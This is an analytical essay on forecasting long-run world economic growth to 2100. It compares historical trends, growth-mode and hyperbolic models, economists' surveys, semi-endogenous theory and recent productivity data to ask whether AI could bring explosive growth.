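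By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The Americas had farming and cities. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, but had tools that Tasmanians lacked, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The population of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

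Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely by luck alone. But a larger landmass has not only more people but also more species worth domesticating and more neighbouring societies to learn from, while a tiny group can lose a skill when the few people who have it die. Jared Diamond argued that geography also mattered because crops spread much more easily from east to west, through similar climates, than from north to south, which favoured Eurasia over Africa and the Americas.

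Even if population explains the ranking, a comparison at one date shows only that larger populations had advanced further by then, not whether they did so steadily or in jumps. Fitting Roodman's model to each region separately would have been a better test. He considered this but found the data too thin. McEvedy and Jones, for example, estimate the population of the Americas at only seven dates before European contact.

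### Hanson's exponential modes

The economist Hanson (1998) developed the step-change view most fully in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. He describes two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, each with a constant growth rate. In the simplest version, output is the sum of several exponential terms that have all been growing from the start. The fastest-growing term starts too small to make a visible difference for most of history. Once it overtakes the others, the whole economy grows at its rate.

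Adding terms together makes the industrial revolution too abrupt, so Hanson prefers a formula that lets one mode blend gradually into the next. This formula gives these results.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson calls this suggestion "fantastic", but argues that a forecast of the industrial revolution would have seemed just as fantastic to a farmer.

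The model's predictions of when this would happen are much less definite. If industry multiplies world output by as much as hunting or farming did before giving way, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting instead how many times a mode's own contribution doubles while that mode dominates gives 2067 and 2075. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson puts the new doubling time in days but writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

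Hanson tested the approach by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew 37-fold over that century. The simple sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold.

The preferred version has predicted growth less accurately since then. It implies that the world economy should by now be well on its way to doubling every 6.3 years, or growing more than 11 percent a year. Instead, the economy took about 19 years to double after 2000. Another problem is that the hunting mode rests on just two population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE. One is an estimate of half a million people, but Roodman found that the density and land area behind it multiply to 9.65 million.

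### When another jump might come

Explosive growth remains possible even if past growth came in jumps rather than along a hyperbolic curve. Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, makes this point about his own forecasts, which had cited the long acceleration. He thinks his case would be somewhat weaker but would still hold, because new growth modes have appeared before and another could appear. The next jump wouldn't need to be unusually large. Growth has risen roughly fiftyfold since the farming era, and another tenfold rise would take it past 30 percent a year.

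The timing of another jump is much harder to predict. If farming and industry count as two jumps in 12,000 years, the average is one every 6,000 years, and the chance of another by 2100 is about 1 percent. But the economy changes faster than it used to, so perhaps jumps should be counted per doubling of output, which is closer to how Christiano thinks about acceleration. World output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, or seven or eight times per jump. At 3 percent annual growth, it will double about three more times by 2100, which raises the chance of a jump to about a third.

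Two events are too few to show which way of counting is right. Garfinkel suggests that if growth has jumped twice, at least one more jump is probably more likely than not, but he doesn't say by when. Growth could also fall next, if the industrial revolution was a burst of discoveries from a limited stock and that stock runs out. A forecaster who expects AI to cause the next jump this century needs evidence about AI, because the dates of the last two jumps are almost no help.

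## The exponential trend in world output since 1900

Starting in 1900 avoids most of the guesswork about ancient output. Economists have income figures for dozens of countries from that year, and for most of the world from 1950. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year on average since 1900. At that rate, the world economy would be about eleven times as large in 2100 as in 2019.

### Growth by period

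The table uses Maddison's estimates up to 2000 and Roodman's for later years. Both adjust for the lower prices of many goods in poor countries.

| Period | World output, growth per year | Output per person, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1913 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 1973 to 2000 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 2.5% |

Total output has grown only roughly exponentially. Growth was slow between 1913 and 1950, a period with two world wars and the Great Depression. It reached about 5 percent a year in the 1960s, then fell to about 3 percent in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1950, output was more than a third below an exponential curve drawn through the 1900 and 2000 figures. Population explains part of the faster growth after 1950, because its growth rate rose from 0.9 percent a year before 1950 to 1.9 percent after.

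Output grew about 19-fold over the twentieth century, according to Maddison's figures. The series Hanson used rises 37-fold because De Long, who compiled it, added an allowance for the value of new kinds of goods. Growth estimates also depend on how countries are weighted. World Bank figures that convert incomes at market exchange rates give less weight to China and India, so they put growth between 2000 and 2019 at about 3 percent a year instead of 3.7.

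The trend depends on the starting year, even within this short record. Growth appears to speed up if the series starts in 1913 and to slow down if it starts in 1950. Only an average over the whole period gives the steady 3 percent.

That average also hides growth rates that moved in opposite directions in different parts of the world. According to slides from the Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), annual growth per person fell between 1950–1975 and 1975–2000 from 3.4 to 2.2 percent in high-income countries and from 4.2 to 1.7 percent in middle-income ones, but rose from 2.3 to 3.8 percent in low-income ones. The figures for 1900–1925 are much less complete, covering 34 countries with about two-thirds of world income, only three of them low-income.

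### Forecasts in which growth returns to an average

Economists project growth a century ahead mainly to estimate the cost of climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the damage from a tonne emitted today depends partly on how rich the world becomes over that time. According to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), US agencies long relied on five fixed growth scenarios, which critics faulted for understating the uncertainty. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) instead derived a range of forecasts from data on past growth, including a series for 25 countries that goes back to 1870.

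Müller and colleagues built a more detailed model of this kind from income per person in 113 countries. Each country's income has two parts, a worldwide component and the country's own distance from it. The worldwide component closely follows the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the years with data. Its trend growth rate changes slowly according to a rule that, in simplified form, is

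next year's trend growth = μ + ρ × (this year's trend growth − μ) + random shock

where μ is the long-run average growth rate and ρ is a number slightly below 1. If ρ is 0.993, half of any departure from the average disappears in about a century. The economists estimate μ at about 1.9 percent a year. If trend growth were 4 percent today, the model's central forecast would be about 3 percent in a hundred years and about 2.4 percent in two hundred.

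This rule excludes lasting acceleration whatever data the economists use. A century of steadily accelerating growth would raise the estimate of μ and widen the range of forecasts, but the central forecast would still return towards μ. If ρ were exactly 1, the central forecast would be that growth stays at its current rate. Random shocks can raise growth for decades, but they are just as likely to lower it, and faster growth does not make further increases more likely. In the hyperbolic equation, by contrast, higher output always raises the growth rate.

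*Measuring Uncertainty About Long-Run Prediction*, an earlier paper by two of the same economists, Mueller and Watson, relies on a similar assumption. Their method requires growth to be second-order stationary, meaning that its average and variability do not change over time. This allows long swings in the growth rate but rules out a permanent upward drift.

Müller and colleagues forecast that world output per person will grow by 2.0 percent a year over the next century, with a two-in-three chance that the average will fall between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. Catch-up adds little to the forecast because poor countries close the gap very slowly in the model. In the model, a country takes between 78 and 502 years to close half of its gap.

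The width of the forecast range depends heavily on judgment. The economists had to assume in advance how much trend growth was likely to vary, and 118 years of data barely changed that assumption. They capped the standard deviation of trend growth, its typical distance from the average, at 2 percentage points. They say that others might choose differently, but even with double that limit, growth in the model would still return to its average.

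They also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997, then comparing its forecasts with what happened over the next 20 to 40 years. The 1987 and 1997 forecasts did well. The 1977 forecasts placed many countries too high relative to the worldwide component, and about half of them ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted ranges. These tests are useful evidence about ordinary growth, but they cannot show how well the model would predict a large acceleration, because none occurred in those years.

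When economists extended the forecasts to 2300 for climate research, they also trimmed the extreme tails. They considered average growth above 5 percent a year implausible over such a long period, since no country has ever sustained it. This trimming would have removed any explosive growth path if the model had produced one.

### Models with a fixed rate of technological progress

Other projections use a model of how the economy produces its output. Davidson reviewed several projections to 2100 and found that most assume technology improves at a constant percentage rate and take the size of the workforce from population forecasts, often those of the United Nations. Only capital, such as machines and buildings, depends on the output the model projects, because people invest part of each year's output.

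Capital cannot sustain faster growth alone. If it earns 40 percent of income, a standard version of the model gives

output growth = 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × (technology growth + workforce growth)

In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, because investment is a share of output. Replacing capital growth with output growth in the equation leaves

output growth = technology growth + workforce growth

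If technology improves by 1.5 percent a year and the workforce grows by 0.5 percent, output grows by 2 percent. For output to grow by 30 percent with the same growth in technology and workforce, capital would have to grow by 72 percent a year. Capital could not keep growing that fast, because investment would soon be too small relative to the capital stock. Higher investment can speed up growth for a while, but each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers has barely changed.

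Long-run growth in these models therefore depends on the modeller's assumptions about technology and population. Davidson finds that the models typically project per-person growth of 1 to 2 percent a year. Most assume steady technological progress because technology has improved steadily since 1900, so their agreement with the historical growth trend gives no independent reason to expect that trend to continue. The models are reasonable tools for working out what happens if this century resembles the last one, but not for estimating how likely that is.

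### A survey of economists

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a statistical forecast with a survey of economists' opinions. In principle, experts can account for new developments that are not yet visible in the data. *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2013), an early plan for the survey, proposed recruiting specialists in growth, trade and development, climate-economy modelers, and members of the University of Chicago business school's panel of prominent economists. None of these groups was chosen for knowledge of AI. Sixteen experts took part, according to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*.

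The experts saw a graph of annual growth rates from 1900 to 2000 and answered a warm-up question about recent American growth. They then estimated the average annual growth of income per person in the world and in several groups of countries, giving their 10th, 25th, 50th (median), 75th and 90th percentiles. An expert's 90th percentile is the rate they think growth has a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

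The combined answers gave an average growth rate of 2.06 percent a year for the world from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. Christensen and colleagues emphasise that this range is wide compared with those in earlier climate research. People would be about 2.3 times as rich in 2100 as in 2010 if growth averaged one standard deviation below the central figure, and about 17 times as rich if it averaged one standard deviation above.

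The central figure is close to the results of an unpublished survey that Nordhaus sent to seven economists in 1995. According to Christensen, their medians averaged 2.2 percent. The central figure is also close to actual growth since 2010. Income per person grew a little over 2 percent a year between 2010 and 2024 according to the International Monetary Fund, or about 1.7 percent according to World Bank figures at market exchange rates.

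### Whether 30 percent is 25 standard deviations away

If the experts' beliefs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the survey all but rules out explosive growth. Growth of 30 percent a year is about 28 percentage points, or 25 standard deviations, above the experts' average, and the chance of a result that extreme would be far below one in a trillion. Davidson also notes that normal curves fit the experts' answers well and would give explosive growth a probability far below 1 percent.

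The calculation of 25 standard deviations compares explosive growth, which could last for only part of the century, with the experts' estimates of average growth over 90 years. Explosive growth late in the century would raise the 90-year average by much less than 28 points.

Suppose income per person grows by 2 percent a year for 80 years and by 30 percent a year for ten. The first 80 years multiply income by 1.02^80, or about 4.9. The other ten multiply it by 1.3^10, or about 13.8. Together they multiply it by about 67, and the steady growth rate that gives the same result over 90 years is

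67^(1/90) − 1 = 4.8 percent a year

That is only about 2.4 standard deviations above the experts' average. The next table gives the same calculation for other paths.

| Path from 2010 to 2100 | Average growth per year | Standard deviations above 2.06% | Chance of an average at least this high, on a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 80 years, 30% for 10 | 3.9% | 1.6 | 1 in 19 |
| 2% for 80 years, 30% for 10 | 4.8% | 2.4 | 1 in 130 |
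| 2% for 70 years, 30% for 20 | 7.6% | 5.0 | 1 in 3 million |
| 2% for 40 years, 30% for 50 | 16.7% | 13.1 | Less than 1 in 10^37 |
| 30% for all 90 years | 30% | 24.9 | Less than 1 in 10^130 |

The survey is strong evidence that these economists did not expect explosive growth to begin around 2050 and continue. It is much weaker evidence about whether they expected a burst in the 2090s. The last column does not give the probability of explosive growth, because different paths can produce the same average. Steady growth of 4.8 percent a year, for example, would give the same average as the second path without any explosion.

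An earlier version of the survey would have been more informative. In 2013, Christensen planned to ask separately about 2010–2025, 2025–2050, 2050–2075 and 2075–2100. If growth ran at 30 percent for ten years of the last period and 2 percent for the other fifteen, it would average about 12 percent over that period, which would be hard to mistake for ordinary growth. The final survey covered only 2010–2050 and 2010–2100, so the later decades appear only as part of a 90-year average.

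Even the figure of 1 in 130 depends on the shape of the normal curve above the 90th percentile, the highest percentile the experts gave. Davidson reports that every expert's 90th percentile was below 5 percent a year. He acknowledges that these answers are compatible with a 9 percent chance of explosive growth, though he doubts that the experts believed anything like that.

Combining the experts' answers also hides their disagreement. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's interim results from 11 experts include a normal curve fitted to each expert's answers. The curves' averages range from 0.6 to 4.3 percent a year, and their standard deviations range from 0.17 to 2.16 percentage points. The project's combined curve gives about a 1.5 percent chance that average growth will exceed 4.8 percent. Calculating that chance separately for each expert and then averaging gives about 6 percent. The combined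 curve is narrower because the project averaged the experts' percentiles first, which removes most of the disagreement between them.

About half of the 6 percent comes from the one expert whose average was 4.3 percent. That expert's fitted curve has a 90th percentile above 5 percent, so if Davidson's description of the final survey is right, the expert's answer must have changed or been dropped. Without that answer, the average chance is still about 3 percent, twice the figure from the combined curve.

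In the statistical model of Müller and colleagues, explosive growth is very unlikely even as a short burst rather than a 90-year average. The model generates growth year by year, so it gives a probability for a decade of 30 percent growth. Trend growth of 30 percent would be at least 14 standard deviations above the long-run average, even with the largest standard deviation they allow. But that result depends on assuming that growth always returns to a stable average, and the survey experts did not commit to that assumption.

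A low probability from the survey would also carry more weight if the experts had considered the reasons to expect explosive growth. Davidson points out that the survey gave them no information about the acceleration before 1900 and did not prompt them to consider advanced AI. On average, they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specialising in it. Surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked economists about AI directly.

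Growth since 2010 has matched the experts' central forecast, but this is weak evidence against explosive growth later. The path with ten years of 30 percent growth also includes 80 years of 2 percent growth, so the two forecasts would look the same so far.

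## Two percent growth per person in the leading economies

The frontier trend tracks income per person in the United States, so it leaves out population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, which also raise world output. American income per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year since 1870, or 1.7 percent on Roodman's figures, which start in 1820.

The usual figure of 2 percent is rounded. Between 2026 and 2100, income would rise 3.7-fold at 1.8 percent a year and 4.3-fold at 2 percent. That difference matters for estimates of climate damage but hardly at all for the question of explosive growth, because an economy growing at 30 percent a year would grow 3.7-fold in five years.

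### The record in four economies

The steadiness belongs mainly to the United States. Maddison's estimates of growth in income per person since 1500 are as follows.

| Period | United States | Britain | France | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
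| 1950 to 1973 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 1973 to 2001 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Davidson describes the Great Depression as the only real exception to the American trend, and acknowledges that the trend is less striking in England and Western Europe. France and its neighbours grew at about 4 percent a year after the Second World War, while they rebuilt and adopted American technology. That was catch-up growth, so it isn't evidence against steady growth at the technological frontier.

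Britain fits the two percent trend less well. In 1870 it was the leading industrial economy, with income per person about 30 percent higher than America's. A forecaster at the time would have treated Britain as the frontier, but British growth then averaged only about 1 percent a year until 1950. The United States looks like the natural choice today partly because it later overtook Britain. So the evidence for steady growth at the frontier is essentially one country's record, and economists chose that country in hindsight.

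The starting year matters too. American growth was faster after 1870 than in the fifty years before, and British growth was about five times as fast in the period after 1820 as in the one before. Early income figures are poor, but the economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, gives an argument for the acceleration that barely depends on them. He takes it from Lant Pritchett, who pointed out that people cannot survive below some minimum income. Jones puts American income today at about 100 times that minimum. At 1.8 percent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 260 years. If income had always grown at that rate, Americans would have been at the minimum in the 1760s and below it before then, so growth must have been much slower for most of history.

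The trend a forecaster finds therefore depends on the starting year. Growth accelerates in a series that starts in 1700 and is steady in one that starts in 1870. It slows in a series that starts in 1950, because American growth fell from 2.5 percent a year to 1.9 percent after 1973 and has been even lower since 2000.

### New technologies that did not raise the trend

The best argument for using the frontier trend as a base rate is that it held through several technologies that people expected to transform the economy. Electricity, computers and the internet all spread through the American economy after 1870, and none of them moved growth far from 2 percent for long. The closest to an exception was 1950 to 1973, when growth ran about 0.7 percentage points above its long-run average. A forecaster who knows only that AI is another such technology should expect a similarly small or brief effect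 on growth.

Jones explains the pattern with Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall, and people spend a smaller share of their income on what it makes. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But agriculture, once about half of American output, is now only a couple of percent of it, so even productivity gains like that add almost nothing to overall growth. Something similar has happened with computing. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year, while the growth of the whole economy has, if anything, slowed.

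If an industry accounts for 10 percent of spending and its productivity rises 30 percent a year, it adds about 3 percentage points to growth across the economy. If falling prices then cut its share of spending to 1 percent, the same progress adds only 0.3 points. Activities that have not improved, such as fixing a broken leg or travelling across town, hold growth back. Jones calls these activities bottlenecks and expects them to limit AI-driven growth too.

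Another possible reading of the record is that computers added a good deal to growth while older sources were running out, so the total held steady. Nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers. On this reading, keeping growth at 2 percent takes a major new technology, and AI might be the next one. Neither reading supports a forecast of 30 percent growth. Jones allows that AI might change the pattern if it could do everything, which no earlier technology could, but he doubts that it will.

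The record of the leading economies also counts against a simple feedback from income to growth. American income per person has risen about fifteenfold since 1870. If the growth rate had risen with income as in the hyperbolic equation, with Roodman's B of 0.55, it would have more than quadrupled, from 1.8 to about 8 percent a year. It didn't rise, even though American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, according to a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and two colleagues.

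### Why growth might have been steady

Chad Jones had offered an explanation in 1995, in what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Research drives growth in the model, but the long-run pace depends on population, which the model takes as given. In simplified form,

technology growth = c × R ÷ A^β

where R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The number β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero, the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year as technology advances. Growth stays constant only if R rises as fast as A^β, which means that in the long run

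technology growth = growth in the number of researchers ÷ β

Suppose that β is 2 and that 100 researchers currently improve technology by 2 percent a year. At that rate, technology doubles in 35 years. Each further 1 percent improvement then takes four times as much research, because 2^2 = 4. With only 100 researchers, growth would fall to 0.5 percent. If their number has risen by 4 percent a year, there are about 400, and growth is still 2 percent. After another 35 years, keeping growth at 2 percent takes 1,600 researchers.

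This explains how research could expand so much in the twentieth century while growth stayed the same, which is hard to account for if every researcher adds a fixed percentage to technology. For example, Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The same model implies that 2 percent growth will not last. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because at some point everyone would be a researcher, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century. If the number of researchers in the example grew by only 1 percent a year from now on, technology growth would fall slowly towards 0.5 percent, reaching about 1.1 percent after 35 years and about 0.8 percent in 2100. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the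 next doubling of technology would take 75 years instead of 35.

American growth seems to contradict the model. By Roodman's figures, US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person did not fall with it. This is partly because Americans also use ideas from other countries, and partly because a rising share of people went into research and people stayed longer in education. Chad Jones estimated in 2002 that these last two changes explained about 80 percent of recent American growth, and that world population growth explained less than 20 percent. This reconciles the model with the data but worsens the outlook for growth, because neither the research share nor time in education can rise indefinitely.

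Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth is the ultimate reason growth has been steady since 1900. He therefore thinks that, without a large advance in AI, growth is more likely to slow this century than to continue at 2 percent. If he is right, even people who reject explosive growth should not simply extend the frontier trend. The semi-endogenous model explains the past 150 years well, and forecasts based on it are lower than those based on the trend.

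### The knife-edge problem

Economists have found it surprisingly hard to build a model in which steady growth is the natural outcome. Most models that try to explain technological progress give a constant growth rate only if some parameter has one exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. If the parameter is even slightly different, growth heads towards either infinity or zero.

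Chad Jones's equation can be used to show how it arises. Suppose the number of researchers depends on how much output is available to pay them, and not on population, so that R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

technology growth = c × A^(1 − β)

If β is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is constant. If β is 0.9, growth rises with the level of technology, and the model becomes the hyperbolic equation with a B of 0.1. If β is 1.1, growth slows toward zero. Nobody has a good reason to expect β to be exactly 1. Roodman concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain than constant growth, which appears in standard models only when economists assume it.

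Roughly steady growth over 150 years doesn't require β to be exactly 1, though, because a small deviation would be hard to see in the data. Suppose technology has risen fifteenfold since 1870, as income has. Growth would then have risen from 1.8 to about 2.4 percent with a β of 0.9, or fallen to about 1.4 percent with a β of 1.1. American growth has varied by about that much.

A β slightly below the knife-edge value would not produce explosive growth this century either. If growth starts at 2 percent and β is 0.9, technology would have to improve more than 500-billion-fold before growth reached 30 percent, and the explosion would be 500 years away. The knife-edge problem is a good reason to doubt that 2 percent growth will last forever, but a much weaker reason to expect a dramatic change by 2100.

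The semi-endogenous model does not need an exact β, but it needs population to grow at a constant rate forever, which is also a knife-edge condition. In 2007, the economist Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models needs some such condition to produce constant growth. His proof leaves open whether something in the economy makes the condition hold. In a model that Pietro Peretto published in 2020, for example, market forces make it hold. Research alone would make growth accelerate, but it also attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly, and just enough of them enter to keep growth constant.

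Davidson finds two of that model's implications implausible. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. And if a government banned new firms, output would reach infinity in finite time. He still thinks some other balancing force may exist. Oded Galor and David Weil proposed one in 2000, in which faster growth leads people to have fewer children, which slows growth again.

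After searching for a convincing explanation, Davidson was more inclined to see the steady period as temporary. It could be a pause in a longer acceleration, or a stage between past acceleration and a future slowdown. That seems fair, but it widens the range of forecasts in both directions without favouring faster growth over slower.

### Whether productivity grows by equal steps

Some economists doubt that growth was exponential. Their argument concerns total factor productivity, which The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as roughly a technology multiplier that makes workers and machines more productive. Economists measure its growth indirectly, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output.

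*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year but by only 1 percent a year when it reaches 200, fifty years later. Income per person can rise faster than productivity because people also accumulate more capital, but its percentage growth rate falls in the same way.

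Philippon used British data for 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890. According to his business school, NYU Stern, American productivity has grown in a straight line for about 90 years, and the additive model outperforms the exponential one in every country with data. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) used Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability for each model and update it on the data. The American data favoured the additive model even though they gave it a low prior probability. They report that professional forecasts and productivity data from other countries also fit the additive model and not the exponential one.

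The difference is large by 2100. If productivity is growing by 1 percent a year today, constant percentage growth would raise it by 109 percent over the next 74 years. Growth in equal yearly steps would raise it by 74 percent, and the growth rate would have fallen below 0.6 percent by then.

*Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* sums up two objections from critics: that exponential curves look better over longer periods when the comparison is fair, and that the straight line's success in recent data has more to do with how each model treats errors than with the shape of growth. Productivity jumps around from year to year, and one model may assume that the jumps stay the same size in absolute terms while another assumes that they grow with productivity. The first could then fit the data better because it describes the jumps better, even if its trend line is no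 better.

The long-run objection is persuasive. If productivity had always grown in steps of today's size, it would have been zero only a few centuries ago, so the steps must have been smaller in the past. Additive growth may well describe the long periods between changes in step size, in which case a forecast to 2100 depends on whether AI will bring the next change. If no change is expected, the additive model implies growth below 2 percent, as the semi-endogenous model does.

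### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

A forecaster can also look for signs that the trend is already breaking. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) worked out which signs should appear if information technology were about to make growth take off. Computers and software would be replacing labour, so capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital would both be rising. Productivity growth would also be rising.

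Two of his six tests, using data up to about 2014, gave weakly positive results, and even those put the acceleration far in the future. In his simulations, growth passes 20 percent a year once capital earns about 80 percent of income. On the trend he fitted, capital's share was rising by a little under half a percentage point a year and would not reach 80 percent until about 2100.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the tests every month and adds indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation. The table compares its ratings of 1 July 2026 with Nordhaus's results.

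| Expected sign | Nordhaus, data to about 2014 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Weakly positive | Strong |
| Capital grows faster than output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Weakly positive | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
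| Official statistics miss large productivity gains | Negative | Not tracked |

The lab rates six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It concludes that there is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. Both indicators were already climbing long before modern AI, so they could earn a strong rating just by continuing to climb. All the indicators that measure output or productivity growth are rated neutral.

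Davidson accepts such tests as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will come within about twenty years, but thinks they are weak evidence about later decades. This is reasonable because the signs Nordhaus looked for would appear only once AI was doing a large share of the economy's work.

### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

Output per hour has recently grown faster than it did in the 2010s. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* gave a first estimate of 2.1 percent growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, raised the estimate to 2.4 percent. Output per hour usually grows somewhat faster than income per person, because people have come to work fewer hours, so these figures should be compared with past growth in output per hour.

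| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade and is now close to its average since 1947. The bureau reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But its preliminary estimate had been 3.6 percent, and a single quarter is very weak evidence of a trend.

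Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, sees the recovery as the start of a larger upturn. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He thinks firms spent years learning to use AI, which took effort without raising output, and are now entering a "harvest phase". He added that confirming this would take several more periods of strong growth.

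The timing of the pickup counts against him. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that it mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, though they think large effects are likely later. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that strips out the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent.

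Building data centers has raised output more visibly, but still not by much. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that the United States imported about three-quarters of this, mostly as computers, and imports do not count towards American output. The building boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices also make people feel richer and spend more, and including this effect brings the figure to about 0.6 percent.

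These are one-off increases in the level of output, built up over about two years by extra spending, and they would not keep raising growth unless the spending kept rising. A lasting change in the trend would have to come from productivity, where Furman finds the signs of an AI effect "debatable and not large". Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese news report from July, quotes Furman's best guess that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year in the coming years, not to the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. That would be a large gain by recent standards, but the new rate would be only 0.3 points above the average since 1947.

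## Arguments for preferring one trend over another

Some arguments for preferring one growth trend over another rest on the quality of the data or the range of growth rates seen so far. Others rest on what caused growth to speed up and then stop speeding up. The arguments about causes are the strongest, and they depend on what AI will be able to do.

### Better data for recent years

The most common reason for preferring the trends since 1870 or 1900 is that the data are better and the period is more like the present. Both claims are true. The data come from national statistics rather than guesses, and an economy with electricity and universities is a better guide to 2050 than one of farmers and herders.

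Good data over a short period can't show how often the growth trend changes. A forecast to 2100 covers 74 years, and the American record since 1870 contains only two separate stretches of that length, which allows one comparison. The next table shows how little that comparison can establish, assuming that lasting accelerations occur at random at some average rate.

| Average gap between accelerations | Chance of none in 150 years | Chance of at least one by 2100 |
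|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5% | 77% |
| 100 years | 22% | 52% |
| 300 years | 61% | 22% |
| 1,000 years | 86% | 7% |

Steady growth for 150 years is good evidence that growth does not accelerate every 50 years. But it is poor evidence about whether accelerations come every 300 years or every 1,000, and an acceleration by 2100 is three times as likely if they come every 300. Davidson therefore gives more weight to the recent data when forecasting the near future, and more to the long series the further ahead the forecast goes.

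The case for the long series weakens if a forecaster counts doublings of output instead of years. The period since 1900 makes up 1 percent of the record since 10,000 BCE but contains about a third of the doublings. On a hyperbolic curve with Roodman's B of 0.55, that many doublings should have raised the growth rate about sevenfold. The actual rate rose by about half, from 2.5 percent a year before the First World War to 3.7 percent after 2000. Growth on a hyperbolic curve depends on the size of the economy and not on the date, so people who believe in the curve have particular reason to take the last century seriously.

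### Growth far outside the observed range

World output has never grown by much more than 5 percent a year for long, but Davidson argues that this does not make a forecast of 30 percent absurd, because the same reasoning would have failed before. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Anyone who treated past growth rates as a limit would have wrongly ruled out 0.3 percent in 1300 and 3 percent in 1800.

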